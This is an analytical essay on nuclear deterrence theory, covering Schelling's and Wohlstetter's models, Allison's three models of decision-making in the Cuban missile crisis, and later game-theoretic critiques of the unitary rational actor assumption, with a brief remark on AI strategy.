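# Organizations, accidents and the unitary rational actor: critiques of nuclear deterrence theory and their use in AI strategy

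## What deterrence theory assumes about states

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. *Some Thoughts on Deterrence* (Vick, 1983) traces the underlying idea to Thucydides, whose envoy from Corcyra tells the Athenians that an alliance will make their enemies hesitate. It became a formal theory only after 1945, and much of the work came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California with close ties to the US Air Force. There the analyst Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence would be hard to maintain, and the economist Schelling supplied much of the mathematics in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

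Deterrence theorists usually wrote about "the United States" or "the Soviet Union" as if each were one person weighing gains and losses. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Allison (1968) objected that governments are collections of large organizations and rival officials. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, and Scott Sagan, another political scientist, later studied how these organizations handle nuclear weapons and how accidents happen. The same criticism applies to AI strategy, where writers often treat a company or a government as a single actor.

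### The deterrence condition

Suppose a government is considering an attack. If the victim does not retaliate, the attacker gains B. If the victim does retaliate, the attacker loses C. Peace counts as zero. Writing p for the probability of retaliation, as the attacker estimates it, the expected value of attacking is (1 − p)B − pC. The attack is a bad bet when that figure falls below zero, which happens when

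$$p > \frac{B}{B + C}$$

Vick's sample case has a gain of 10 and a loss of 10. At a retaliation probability of 80%, attacking has an expected value of −6, and the attacker breaks even at 50%. If the loss is 1,000 instead, which is closer to what people mean by nuclear retaliation, the break-even probability drops to 10/1,010, or about 1%. The defender then only has to persuade the attacker that the chance of retaliation is higher than that.

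This is roughly why Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the "structural" school, thought nuclear peace was so robust. *Deterrence Theory* (Quackenbush 2010) summarizes his view: in a world with only conventional weapons, a state can sensibly attack when it thinks it will probably succeed, but the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter it.

Two well-known difficulties arise even before organizations are considered. The first concerns the numbers, which Vick calls arbitrary. He sees little evidence that leaders reason this way, and he points out that people tend to round very small probabilities down to zero. Otherwise, a passenger who put an infinitely negative value on death could never board a flight. An attacker who rounds 1% down to zero will attack however large C is. Vick concludes that the defender has to keep the perceived chance of retaliation well above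 a threshold that nobody can locate.

The other difficulty is credibility. Retaliating after an attack restores nothing and may invite another, so it is unclear why a rational victim would do it. Schelling's best-known answer is the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the defender takes steps that raise the risk of a catastrophic war nobody wants, rather than threatening to choose one. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare objects that classical theorists need players who are rational when being deterred and irrational when deterring others. The alternative he developed with Marc Kilgour allows some states to prefer fighting to giving in, which makes their threats believable. This is a substantial improvement, but each state is still a single player with one ranking of outcomes.

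### Second-strike capability and the stable balance

The probability p depends on the victim's will to retaliate and on whether it has anything left to retaliate with. The journalist Richard Rovere, assuming that the bombs would arrive, claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in very strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survived on the ground would then be roughly one in a hundred thousand, far below the 1% that the worked example requires.

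To deter, a force needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles to this capability. The force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, have the fuel to reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

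Schelling built his idea of a "stable balance" on the same distinction. Two sides can be equally strong and still be in great danger, like two gunfighters in a Western, either of whom can kill the other by drawing first. The balance is stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. Disarmament can therefore make the balance less stable. In Schelling's example, each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, and a defender needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately. An attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to fewer than 100, more than 800 to do the same to a force of 400, and more than 2,400 for a force of 800. Schelling warned that the example was too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races.

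### One actor, one set of goals, chosen actions

Schelling wrote that a theory of strategy assumes "behavior motivated by a conscious calculation of advantages", and that this calculation rests on an "explicit and internally consistent value system". He added that the results might be "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature". Allison cites the first part of this admission in his 1968 paper and credits Schelling with stating what most strategists left implicit.

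Three assumptions sit inside the deterrence condition.

- There is one actor. "The attacker" estimates p, and no other part of the government holds a different estimate that matters.
- That actor has one set of goals, so B and C can each be a single number. In an actual government the air force, the foreign ministry and the head of state may put very different values on the same outcome.
- What the state does is something it chose. An attack happens because the actor compared attacking with waiting and preferred to attack.

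A state that fits this description is a unitary rational actor. Allison calls explanations that assume such a state Model I. He contrasts it with Model II, in which government action is the output of organizational routines, and Model III, in which it results from bargaining among officials.

The usual defense of the rationality assumption is that critics misread it. Quackenbush separates procedural rationality, which means gathering information and calculating carefully, from instrumental rationality, which means only that an actor facing two outcomes takes the one it prefers. Deterrence theorists need to assume only instrumental rationality. A frightened or badly informed leader may still be rational in this sense, and Quackenbush thinks it close to impossible to prove that any leader was not. This seems a fair answer to psychologists but a much weaker one to the organizational critics,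 because instrumental rationality still requires someone who has preferences and makes a choice. A faulty circuit or a misunderstood order could launch a missile without any leader choosing to launch it or acting against their preferences.

The deterrence condition does not account for accidental war. Let q be the chance, in a given year, that a false warning, a mechanical fault or an unauthorized act starts a nuclear war. Raising C from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the retaliation probability needed for deterrence, B/(B + C), from about 1% to about 0.1%, but does not change q. Structural theorists more or less concede this. According to Zagare, they hold that war between nuclear rivals becomes ever less likely as its costs rise, and that accidental war is then the gravest remaining threat. So the better their theory works, the larger the share of the danger that comes from accidents, which the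 theory does not cover.

The value of p also depends on organizations. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, notes that the logic favors waiting over attacking only if the defender has survivable forces, adequate warning, and command and control that still works after an attack. Command and control means the people, sensors, communications and rules a state uses to warn its nuclear forces, order them to fire and keep them from firing. Large organizations do this work every day, well or badly, but their performance enters the condition only as a number assumed in advance.

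### What Schelling and Wohlstetter did with accidents

Early theorists did consider some of these problems. Wohlstetter gave accidents a section of his essay, where he listed mechanical and electronic failures, "aberrations of individuals" who might be quite low in the chain of command, and governments that misread ambiguous signals. He also saw that keeping bombers on higher alert, dispersing them and moving them about makes a deliberate attack less attractive but an unintended war more likely.

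Wohlstetter's example of a good compromise was the "fail-safe" procedure for American bombers, in which crews sent out on a warning turn back unless they receive a specific order to continue. The alternative was for crews to fly on to their targets unless someone recalled them. A false alarm and one broken radio could then lead a single aircraft to start a war, and Wohlstetter thought that with hundreds of aircraft and repeated alarms the cumulative probability would rapidly approach certainty. With fail-safe, the retaliatory force loses one bomber if a radio breaks. This is real organizational design, but Wohlstetter put protection against surprise attack ahead of preventing accidents. He wanted planners to reduce the chance of accident where they could do so "without a corresponding increase in vulnerability" to such an attack, and he did not estimate the accident risk that would remain.

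Schelling went further and included accidents in the mathematics. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book, he asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could be driven to war by each one's fear of the other's fear. Peace is worth 1, a successful first strike h, being the victim of one −h, and simultaneous attack 0. P is the chance that the other side attacks even though it should not. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − Ph and striking is worth (1 − P)h, so waiting is better as long as P < 1 − h. If h is 0.5, waiting is better until the chance that the other side will attack by mistake or madness reaches 50%. If both sides' missiles are protected well enough to lower h to 0.1, that threshold rises to 90%. Apparently to his surprise, Schelling found no gradual spiral in this version, because the mutual fears change nothing below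 the threshold and both sides attack at once above it.

Second-strike capability helps with accidents because it gives leaders less reason to respond to one by attacking. Similarly, Allison says it follows from Model I that secure forces on both sides make one accidentally fired missile less likely to escalate into a full exchange.

Schelling calls P "exogenous", meaning that it is supplied from outside the model. It might represent an irrational leader, a wrong guess about the other side's preferences, or someone who launches an attack by mistake. In a later variant, he made part of P internal by giving each side a warning system that can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. Adjusting the system to reduce one error increases the other. A more fearful government will accept more false alarms, which gives its rival reason to be more fearful too. In this version, the fears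 do reinforce each other, and both sides can end up with a higher risk of war than they would have accepted under an enforceable agreement. The model describes this escalation of fear well, but its false alarms come from a fixed trade-off in the equipment, at a setting chosen by a single rational player. It leaves out crews who depart from their instructions and military services whose habits shape the system to suit themselves.

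Schelling's prose is less tidy than his equations, and in places it anticipates his critics. He writes that a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, that officials differ in their values and their estimates of the enemy, and that a person with delegated authority may not decide as the president would have. He used these observations in a theory of threats, in which a government can frighten its opponent by showing that it does not fully control events. His ideal device was a small box containing a roulette wheel, with a known daily chance of setting off total war until the other side complied. Anyone can compute the odds on a roulette wheel, but the odds that a chain of radar operators, duty officers and bomber crews will start a war depend on how their organizations train, equip and reward them, which has to be studied with a different kind of research.

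Quackenbush doubts that inadvertent war, meaning war that no leader decided to start, deserves so much weight in the theory. The standard example is July 1914, and he cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found little evidence that leaders had lost control of events. This is a fair objection to the example, but it is less relevant to nuclear forces, because nothing in 1914 resembled launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. Whether leaders kept control in the nuclear age has to be judged on evidence from that period, and the critics began with its most dangerous episode.

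### The Cuban missile crisis, October 1962

In the summer and autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October. He assembled about fifteen advisers, known as the ExCom (Executive Committee of the National Security Council). According to Allison, they weighed six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a naval blockade. On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade on television, calling it a "quarantine". It took effect on 24 October, and Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered in a private letter to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he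 publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Also that day, a Soviet air-defense unit shot down a U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's authorization, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigational error near the North Pole. That evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within months. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba on 28 October, and the United States lifted the quarantine on 20 November.

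## Reconstructing a decision: Allison on the Cuban missile crisis

Graham Allison completed a doctoral dissertation on the crisis at Harvard in January 1968. He condensed it into the RAND paper later that year, then published a shorter version in the *American Political Science Review* in 1969 and the full study as a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. He asked why the United States responded to the Soviet missiles with a blockade, and gave three answers, each based on different assumptions about what a government is.

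The crisis ought to have suited deterrence theory, because a small group of men spent a week on a single problem with nuclear war at stake. That is about as close as a government can come to one mind weighing its options, and Allison calls their decision an example of the rational model "par excellence". If routines and office politics shaped the outcome even here, they presumably matter more in ordinary government business.

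Allison explains the models by comparing them to a chess game. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one person is trying to win. After several games, the viewer might suspect that a loose alliance of organizations is moving the pieces, each following its own fixed routine. Another possibility is that several players share control of the pieces and bargain over every move. Black could then give up a knight and get nothing in return because the loss benefits the player in charge of the rook.

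Model I was first called "rational policy" and later "rational actor", Model II was first called "organization process" and later "organization behavior", and Model III was called "bureaucratic politics". Allison thought the numbers were safer, because names from ordinary language can cause confusion.

| | Model I | Model II | Model III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A choice by the nation | The output of organizations | The outcome of bargaining among officials |
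| Question about the Soviet missiles | Why did the Soviet Union decide to put them in Cuba? | Which organizations produced which parts of this event? | Who bargained with whom to produce the key decisions? |
| Inference from an action | The nation had a goal that the action served | The organizations were doing much the same yesterday, or had a routine ready | Officials with different aims and unequal power arrived at it together |

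### Model I: the blockade as the best option

In Model I, the analyst treats the nation as a unitary rational actor and works backward from its action to a goal that would have made that action the best choice.

Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two RAND specialists on the Soviet Union, concluded from the choice of missiles that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to overcome the large American lead in strategic weapons. A small number of medium-range missiles would have been enough to defend Cuba, but the Soviets were also installing intermediate-range missiles, which cost more and were easier to spot. Deterrence theory applies the same reasoning in the other direction, predicting a state's choices from their costs.

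Allison's first account of the blockade deliberately follows this style. American nuclear superiority would keep the Soviet Union from using nuclear weapons, and American forces could win any smaller fight in the Caribbean. The United States therefore needed only to show its determination while leaving Khrushchev room to retreat. The other options all had serious drawbacks. The Soviet Union could veto any United Nations action while its crews finished the launch sites. Castro could not hand over the missiles because Soviet troops guarded them. An invasion would pit American soldiers against about 20,000 Soviet ones. An air strike would take at least 500 sorties, kill Russians and amount to a "Pearl Harbor in reverse" by the United States. A blockade was firm without being violent. It left the next move to Khrushchev, and any clash would take place at sea near the United States, where the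 US Navy was strongest.

This is a good explanation, and Allison wrote it to agree roughly with the standard histories. But if Kennedy had bombed the missile sites, a competent analyst could have explained the air strike equally well. The account also takes much for granted, including the date Kennedy learned of the missiles, the list of options and the facts about each option. Allison's other two accounts largely explain where these came from.

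### Model II: governments as collections of routines

Model II came largely from the study of business. Herbert Simon had studied how people in organizations make decisions, and Richard Cyert and James March had built a model of the firm around its internal rules and conflicts in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Allison says he owes a good deal to all three. He warns that government work is less routine and harder to measure than a firm's, and that hardly anyone had studied government agencies in this way.

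In this model the leaders of a government can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what its organizations do. Hundreds of people can act together only if they follow standard operating procedures, the fixed rules by which an organization handles a class of situations. An organization rehearses clusters of these procedures as "programs", such as one for fighting an enemy unit or building a base, and leaders have to choose among the existing programs. Allison compares this to American football, where the quarterback calls a play the team has already practiced. Good procedures give better results on average than treating each case afresh, but they often work badly in unusual cases, and most crises are unusual.

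Organizations also have their own goals, which are mostly to avoid certain outcomes. Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4% more money but a smaller share of military spending, and the Air Force's outburst puzzled civilians in the Pentagon. To cope with uncertainty, organizations prepare for a standard scenario instead of estimating how likely different futures are. According to Allison, the Air Force's Tactical Air Command kept designing planes and training pilots to fight enemy aircraft, even though limited wars like Vietnam were more likely to require support for ground troops.

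We can therefore predict that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. Allison illustrates this with the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941, the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning, news of an unusual change in Japanese codes and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning his papers. Anyone who thought of the Navy as a single rational actor would have expected the fleet to be at sea and patrol planes in the air, but the Navy did the same that day as it had the day before.

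### Why the photographs came on 14 October

Kennedy speculated that he would probably have chosen less prudently if the photographs had come a week later. Allison traces their timing to the ordinary workings of the intelligence agencies.

On 19 September the United States Intelligence Board, the intelligence agencies' senior body, approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The agencies already had evidence that might have suggested otherwise.

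- **Ships.** Two Soviet lumber ships with large hatches had arrived in Cuba riding high in the water, which meant that their cargo was bulky and light. The shipping analysts noticed this and drew the right inference about the cargo. But they knew that the Soviet Union was short of ships, so they saw nothing special in its use of these two.
- **A refugee's report.** Castro's private pilot had boasted, after a night of drinking in Havana, that Cuba had atomic weapons. The report was sitting in a CIA center in Florida with a thousand others, and initial processing took two weeks. Refugees had reported missiles so often that the CIA's file on the subject for 1959 was five inches thick, and in 1959 the Soviet Union had not yet sent Cuba any arms at all.
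- **An agent's sighting.** On 12 September a CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile. Such reports passed from a sub-agent to a master agent and then to the United States, which usually took nine to twelve days. This one reached headquarters on 21 September, two days after the estimate.
- **Aerial photographs.** U-2 flights on 29 August and on 5 and 17 September had found anti-aircraft missiles, which are defensive weapons.

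After 5 September no U-2 flew over western Cuba, where the Soviet crews were at work. On 9 September a U-2 on loan to the Chinese Nationalists was shot down over mainland China. The committee that approved each flight met at once, because its members feared that losing another plane would cause an outcry and end the flights. They decided that pilots should enter Cuban airspace only briefly and concentrate on the eastern half of the island, because the anti-aircraft missiles in the west were almost ready to fire.

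The layout of these anti-aircraft missiles helped reveal the secret. Colonel Wright, an intelligence officer, noticed in the photographs of 5 September that their launchers formed a trapezoid, as they did around strategic missile bases in the Soviet Union. By then the agent's report had also arrived. Between 27 September and 2 October, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency began to suspect that the Soviet Union was placing strategic missiles near San Cristóbal, in the west, and on 4 October the committee approved a flight over the area.

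The flight took place ten days later. At the meeting on 4 October the Defense Department argued that, because the risk of losing the plane had increased, the pilot should be a uniformed officer and the Air Force should take over the flights. The CIA replied that this was an intelligence operation and that its own U-2s were better equipped to evade anti-aircraft missiles. The State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones. Five days later the committee approved a flight plan with Air Force pilots. What happened next is less clear, but several intelligence officials said that an Air Force pilot set out on 9 October in an Air Force U-2, lost engine power and had to descend to restart. After more argument, Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's planes, and one of them photographed the missiles on 14 October.

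Allison calls the ten days a failure "in one sense", but he thinks a failure like this was almost inevitable, because some jobs fall between organizations and a vigorous organization will try to claim them. He doesn't blame the intelligence chiefs either, since he considers their estimate reasonable given the information they had. Sending the agent's report by a faster route would have put agents in danger.

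This is probably the best-documented part of Allison's case, since much of the chronology comes from congressional hearings held in 1963. (One passage of the 1968 paper dates the estimate to 12 September, apparently by mistake, since both versions give the 19th elsewhere.) The evidence shows fairly convincingly that the date of the discovery depended on routines and a quarrel over jurisdiction. It does not show that the agent's report would have changed the estimate if it had arrived two days earlier, because the board would have had just one more sighting to weigh against years of false ones.

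### The air strike that the Air Force did not study

Most members of the ExCom, including the president, at first wanted a "surgical" air strike, a quick attack on the missile sites only. They left the details to the Air Force, which started from an existing plan for massive military action against Cuba. Its plan covered the missile sites, storage depots and airports and, as a courtesy to the Navy, the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. Members of the ExCom repeatedly said they were bewildered by the number of sorties and the likely casualties.

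On Sunday 21 October Kennedy asked once more whether a surgical strike could work. General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the Air Force's tactical forces, answered that he could guarantee no more than 90% effectiveness. Allison writes that this "'fact' was false."

His reason is that the Air Force had never carefully examined a small strike. Its manuals listed the Soviet medium-range missiles as "mobile", so planners assumed that only extensive bombing would be sure to hit them. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving a missile and reassembling it took six days. Officials then reclassified the missiles as "movable", drew up detailed plans for a surgical strike and added it to the options for the end of that week.

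"False" is a little strong, because nobody tried a small strike to see whether it would destroy every missile, and Allison's own Model I account mentions that there might have been missiles the Americans had not found. He does give good evidence that the Air Force's advice rested on a label in a manual. His argument requires only that the president's choice depended on an estimate that neither he nor his advisers had checked.

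The bad estimate helped turn Kennedy away from bombing Soviet troops. Organizational routines can make war less likely as well as more likely, and we can't tell from a single case which is more common.

### The Navy's blockade and the president's

The Navy was responsible for carrying out the blockade and already had a detailed plan. On Tuesday 23 October the British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Kennedy agreed and gave the order over the Navy's protests. Memoirs by two of his aides, Arthur Schlesinger and Theodore Sorensen, present this as a clear win for the president.

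Allison doubted this account and tried to work out where the ships had actually been. On Friday morning a party from the destroyer *John R. Pierce* boarded the freighter *Marcula* 180 miles northeast of Nassau, after the destroyer had trailed it since the previous evening. From this he calculated that the *Pierce* must have been on the Navy's original line, about 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. Officially, the first tanker to go through the blockade was the *Bucharest*, on Thursday 25 October. But on the 26th a crowd in Havana welcomed a different Soviet tanker, the *Vinnitsa*, for having "run" the blockade. At 10 to 20 knots, no tanker could have reached Havana from the line in a day. Allison inferred that the Navy had never moved the line and that Kennedy had quietly let one or more ships through.

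Allison admits that this account is partly speculative, and historians have since checked it against the Navy's records. He had better testimony for the friction itself. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, went to the Navy's command center on 24 October to ask how it would make the first interception. Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, waved the manual of Navy regulations at him and shouted that it was all in there. At the end of the exchange, Anderson suggested that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

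### Model III: bargaining in Kennedy's advisory group

The leaders at the top of these organizations may disagree with one another. In Model III, which owes most to the political scientist Richard Neustadt's work on the presidency, they are players in a game. Each has a job with its own duties, information and bargaining advantages, and something to gain or lose, such as a reputation or a favored program. The best-known line in the paper is "Where you stand depends on where you sit." Established channels determine who has a say on which issue and whose department will carry out the decision. A government's action may be a victory for one group, a compromise or a mistake, and it need not be what anyone intended.

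Allison begins this version before the photographs. Cuba had been Kennedy's weak point since the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, when an American-backed invasion by Cuban exiles failed. The Republicans announced that Cuba would be the dominant issue in the 1962 congressional elections. In September Kennedy responded by stating publicly that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba and that he would act if any appeared. This made the subject awkward for his own officials. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had told him on 22 August that he suspected the Soviet Union was about to send such missiles. McCone then left for a month's honeymoon on the Riviera, where he sent his deputy a stream of telegrams. The deputy knew that Kennedy had received McCone's suspicion coldly and was reluctant to circulate the telegrams outside the CIA.

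The mistaken estimate therefore has two explanations. Under Model II, the crucial report arrived too late, while under Model III, the suspicion already existed but the people who knew of it had reasons not to press it. Both may well be true, but they suggest different remedies, and Allison does not say how much weight each deserves.

When the photographs arrived, the advisers disagreed about what the problem was. McNamara thought "a missile is a missile", wherever it stood, and saw no strategic change worth a risk of nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, saw a chance to get rid of Castro. Robert Kennedy was afraid that his brother would go down in history like Tojo, Japan's prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. The president felt that Khrushchev had lied to him personally and had discredited Kennedy's own public assurances in the middle of a campaign.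 Doing nothing or going to the United Nations would not have solved those problems.

The group reached the blockade in less than a week. McNamara adopted it as a fallback once he understood that the president would insist on strong action. Robert Kennedy had condemned a surprise attack as immoral, which made it hard for his brother to order one. On Wednesday 17 October the president flew to Connecticut for a campaign engagement to avoid raising Soviet suspicions. By the time he returned that evening, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen, who were among the advisers he trusted most, had formed an alliance. The supporters of an air strike included the Joint Chiefs, McCone and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, and Allison thinks Kennedy was influenced more by who they were than by what they argued. The blockade's supporters could also cite the Air Force's own statement that a surgical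 strike was impossible.

Kennedy made a tentative choice on Thursday. On Friday the supporters of bombing reopened the argument, until Robert Kennedy told them that the president could not possibly order an air strike. Sorensen left to draft a speech announcing the blockade, and Acheson withdrew to his farm in Maryland.

Allison believes the blockade might not have happened if any one of these circumstances had been absent. He adds that if the missiles had appeared in April 1961, when Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were not yet in the inner group on national security, the result would most probably have been an air strike. This cannot be checked, because much else was different in April 1961, but it turns Schelling's passing remark about who happens to be in the room into a definite claim about a case. The saying about where people sit fits the Joint Chiefs, but it would hardly have led anyone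 to expect the secretary of defense to lead the opposition to bombing. Allison allows for this by adding that personality and past commitments matter too, which makes the model more realistic but also harder to refute.

### The challenge to deterrence theory

Both the paper and the article contain a short passage on deterrence that has little to do with Cuba. In it, Allison claims that the probability of nuclear attack is more sensitive to several organizational factors than to the balance of forces within the relevant range. In the 1969 version, he says this would not hold if the Soviet Union acquired a credible ability to disarm the United States in a single strike.

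When both sides have secure second-strike forces, the chance of retaliation (p in the earlier notation) is already far above the threshold B/(B + C), so a few hundred missiles more or less hardly change the attacker's decision. A disarming blow is the exception because it would push p toward zero. Short of that, most of what can still vary is q, the yearly chance of a war that nobody chose, and the options leaders have in a crisis. Allison gives four reasons why organizations determine both.

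1. A nuclear attack would consist of members of a missile unit firing rockets. It therefore matters a great deal who is physically able to launch, and under what procedures.
2. The routines by which a state puts its forces on alert affect the chance of an accidental firing and the momentum toward war. In 1914, Allison writes, the Russian Tsar would have known that he was choosing war if he had understood what his order for full mobilization would set in motion.
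3. Leaders can choose only what their organizations have prepared. Tsar Nicholas had two options, full mobilization or none, because partial mobilization was not something his army could carry out.
4. Training and deployment decide what a crisis looks like when it reaches the leaders. Fighting over Berlin seemed more likely than most other routes to nuclear war, so the equipment and training of Soviet troops in East Germany mattered as much as the overall balance.

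The Tsar's example supports the third reason more strongly than the second. The second reason assumes that he did not understand what mobilization meant, but he may have understood it well enough if Trachtenberg is right that leaders in 1914 had not lost control of events. The third reason holds either way, because even a perfectly informed Tsar would have had no limited option. Better briefings would fix a misunderstanding, but creating a limited option would take years of staff work on a different plan.

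Allison makes a parallel argument under Model III. He asks which officials can decide to launch an attack, whether an attack would solve a problem for any of them, and how confusion might produce one by mistake. He is not reassured by the claim that nations do not commit suicide. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned Pearl Harbor, predicted victories for six months to a year and had no confidence in what would follow, yet Japan attacked anyway. Allison still thinks a well-understood stable balance may deter attack, because most officials on each side know what an attack would mean and are on guard against drifting into one.

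Allison's claim that the probability is "more sensitive" to organizational factors than to the balance of forces is quantitative, but he offers no estimates to support it. His four reasons make it plausible that organizational factors matter a great deal. Judging whether they matter more than the balance of forces requires evidence about how nuclear forces are actually run, and he had very little of that in 1968.

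### What one reconstruction can establish

Allison wrote the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999) with the historian Philip Zelikow, who had helped to edit transcripts of Kennedy's secret recordings of the ExCom. They kept the three models but gave Model II its later name. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, quotes a description of the new edition as "completely re-written", with a fresh interpretation of both the theories and the events. The Stanford historian Barton Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revision failed to explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. Bendor and Hammond had already concluded in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that all three models needed substantial reformulation.

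In the 1960s Allison had to work from the public record and a large number of interviews with participants. He admitted that such evidence is poor. Documents seldom record bargaining, and memoir writers handle it "with a velvet glove" because nobody wants to admit to playing politics with national security. Each participant knows only a small part of the story, and memories soon become colored.

Allison's own text illustrates the difficulty. In the Model II account, Kennedy's meeting with the Air Force on 21 October is a real attempt to revive the air strike, and General Sweeney's answer rules it out. In the Model III account, Kennedy has already decided and holds the meeting to "prepare the record" in case the blockade goes wrong. Nobody disputes what Sweeney said, but the accounts differ over whether Kennedy was still considering the air strike, and interviews with his loyal aides were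 unlikely to settle that.

A reconstruction like this can still show that a mechanism operated at least once, as the late report and the quarrel over the U-2 do. One case can also refute a sweeping claim, such as that leaders in a grave crisis rise above the routines of their departments. And because this case should have favored Model I, its findings about organizations are stronger evidence than the same findings from a lower-stakes dispute would be. It cannot show how often such things happen, or how much of the total risk of war they account for. Robert Yin, a specialist in case-study methods whom BetterEvaluation cites, regards the book as a strong example of "analytic generalisation", in which researchers extend the lessons of one case to similar situations, though this does not settle which situations are similar.

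Allison did not claim much more than this. He described the three accounts as ways of generating hypotheses, not testing them, and he called the propositions of Model II "tendencies" that hold more or less, and only under certain conditions. Solids tend to expand when heated, he remarked, but some do not, and organizations are at least as varied as solids.

At the end of the 1968 paper, Allison tried to use the models to predict when North Vietnam would surrender. Under Model I, it would surrender when the costs of fighting exceeded the benefits. Under Model II, it would take longer, because military organizations misjudge their own performance and none of them has a plan for surrendering. Under Model III, it would surrender when power in Hanoi shifted to people who already thought the war was futile. North Vietnam never surrendered, so the war did not show which model predicted best.

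## Testing Allison's models by logic and by later archives

Allison offered his three models as sources of hypotheses, and others did most of the testing. Political scientists asked whether his conclusions follow from his assumptions. Historians compared his accounts of events with naval records, Kennedy's tape recordings and, much later, the testimony of Soviet officers.

### Sorting the models by their assumptions

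Bendor and Hammond classify models of government by the number of decision-makers, whether they share goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. An imperfectly rational person has limited attention and limited ability to calculate. The first three criteria give six types of model.

| | Perfectly rational | Imperfectly rational |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | Cell 1: Model I | Cell 2 |
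| Several, same goals | Cell 3 | Cell 4: Model II at first sight |
| Several, conflicting goals | Cell 5: Model III at first sight | Cell 6: Models II and III on a closer reading |

Models II and III both belong in cell 6, probably with incomplete information. Model II shares with cell 4 its people of limited abilities who follow rules, but Allison also describes parochial priorities and organizational "imperialism", which are conflicts over goals. Model III looks like a contest among shrewd bargainers, as in cell 5, but it includes misunderstandings, overlooked options and officials too busy to pay attention.

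Models II and III are hard to test against each other because an official in cell 6 can be both slow and self-interested, so evidence of either trait fits both models. Allison traced the mistaken September estimate to a slow report under Model II and to a reluctant deputy under Model III.

Officials can also disagree about policy when they share the same goals. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs may all have wanted to protect the United States and disagreed only about what the missiles changed. If so, we would expect them to try to persuade each other rather than trade concessions. Bendor and Hammond think Allison's account doesn't settle whether their goals conflicted. They admit that better evidence would be hard to get, because an official whose goals differ from the president's has good reason to pretend that the two disagree only about means.

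Allison said little about cells 3 and 4, in which everyone wants the same thing and still fails to coordinate. This seems a serious gap for anyone interested in accidents. In one of Bendor and Hammond's examples, a U-2 pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, presumably without meaning to alarm Moscow.

### The rational actor with an opponent

Bendor and Hammond also complain that Allison made Model I too weak. His rational state usually has one goal, decides once and faces no uncertainty. Rational choice theory requires none of these limits. The Soviet Union could have cared about the strategic balance, the defense of Cuba and American prestige at once, and Kennedy could have weighed how his choice would affect his country's reputation for years afterward.

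The biggest omission is the opponent. When the result depends on what two governments do, neither can pick its best option without considering what the other will do. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which each side does as well as it can given the other's choice.

Bendor and Hammond illustrate this with the game of chicken. If both governments concede, each gets 0. If one presses on and the other concedes, the first gets 8 and the second gets −3. If both press on, each gets −10. The game has two equilibria in which one side presses on and the other concedes, and we cannot predict from rationality alone which side will concede.

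The same payoffs allow a third equilibrium, in which each government presses on with probability 8/15. At that probability, both options have an expected payoff of −1.6 for the other side, so it has no reason to change. Both governments then press on about 28% of the time (64/225). Two perfectly rational, unified states can therefore end up in the outcome both like least, even without organizational routines or bureaucratic politics.

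A second game is closer to the Cuban case. If the United States inspects the island intensively, the Soviet Union does better to send no missiles. If it sends none, the United States does better to inspect casually and save the effort. But casual inspection gives the Soviet Union a reason to send missiles, which makes intensive inspection worthwhile again. If the two sides choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is for each to choose at random with certain odds. A rational American government would then allow some gaps in its surveillance, so a gap by itself isn't evidence against Model I. This doesn't displace Allison's account of the missing U-2 flights, for which he had evidence about what the committee discussed.

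Bendor and Hammond conclude that Allison never gave rational choice a fair test. They acknowledge that much of the game theory of incomplete information came after his book, but Schelling's 1958 paper on surprise attack had already modeled a rational actor facing an opponent.

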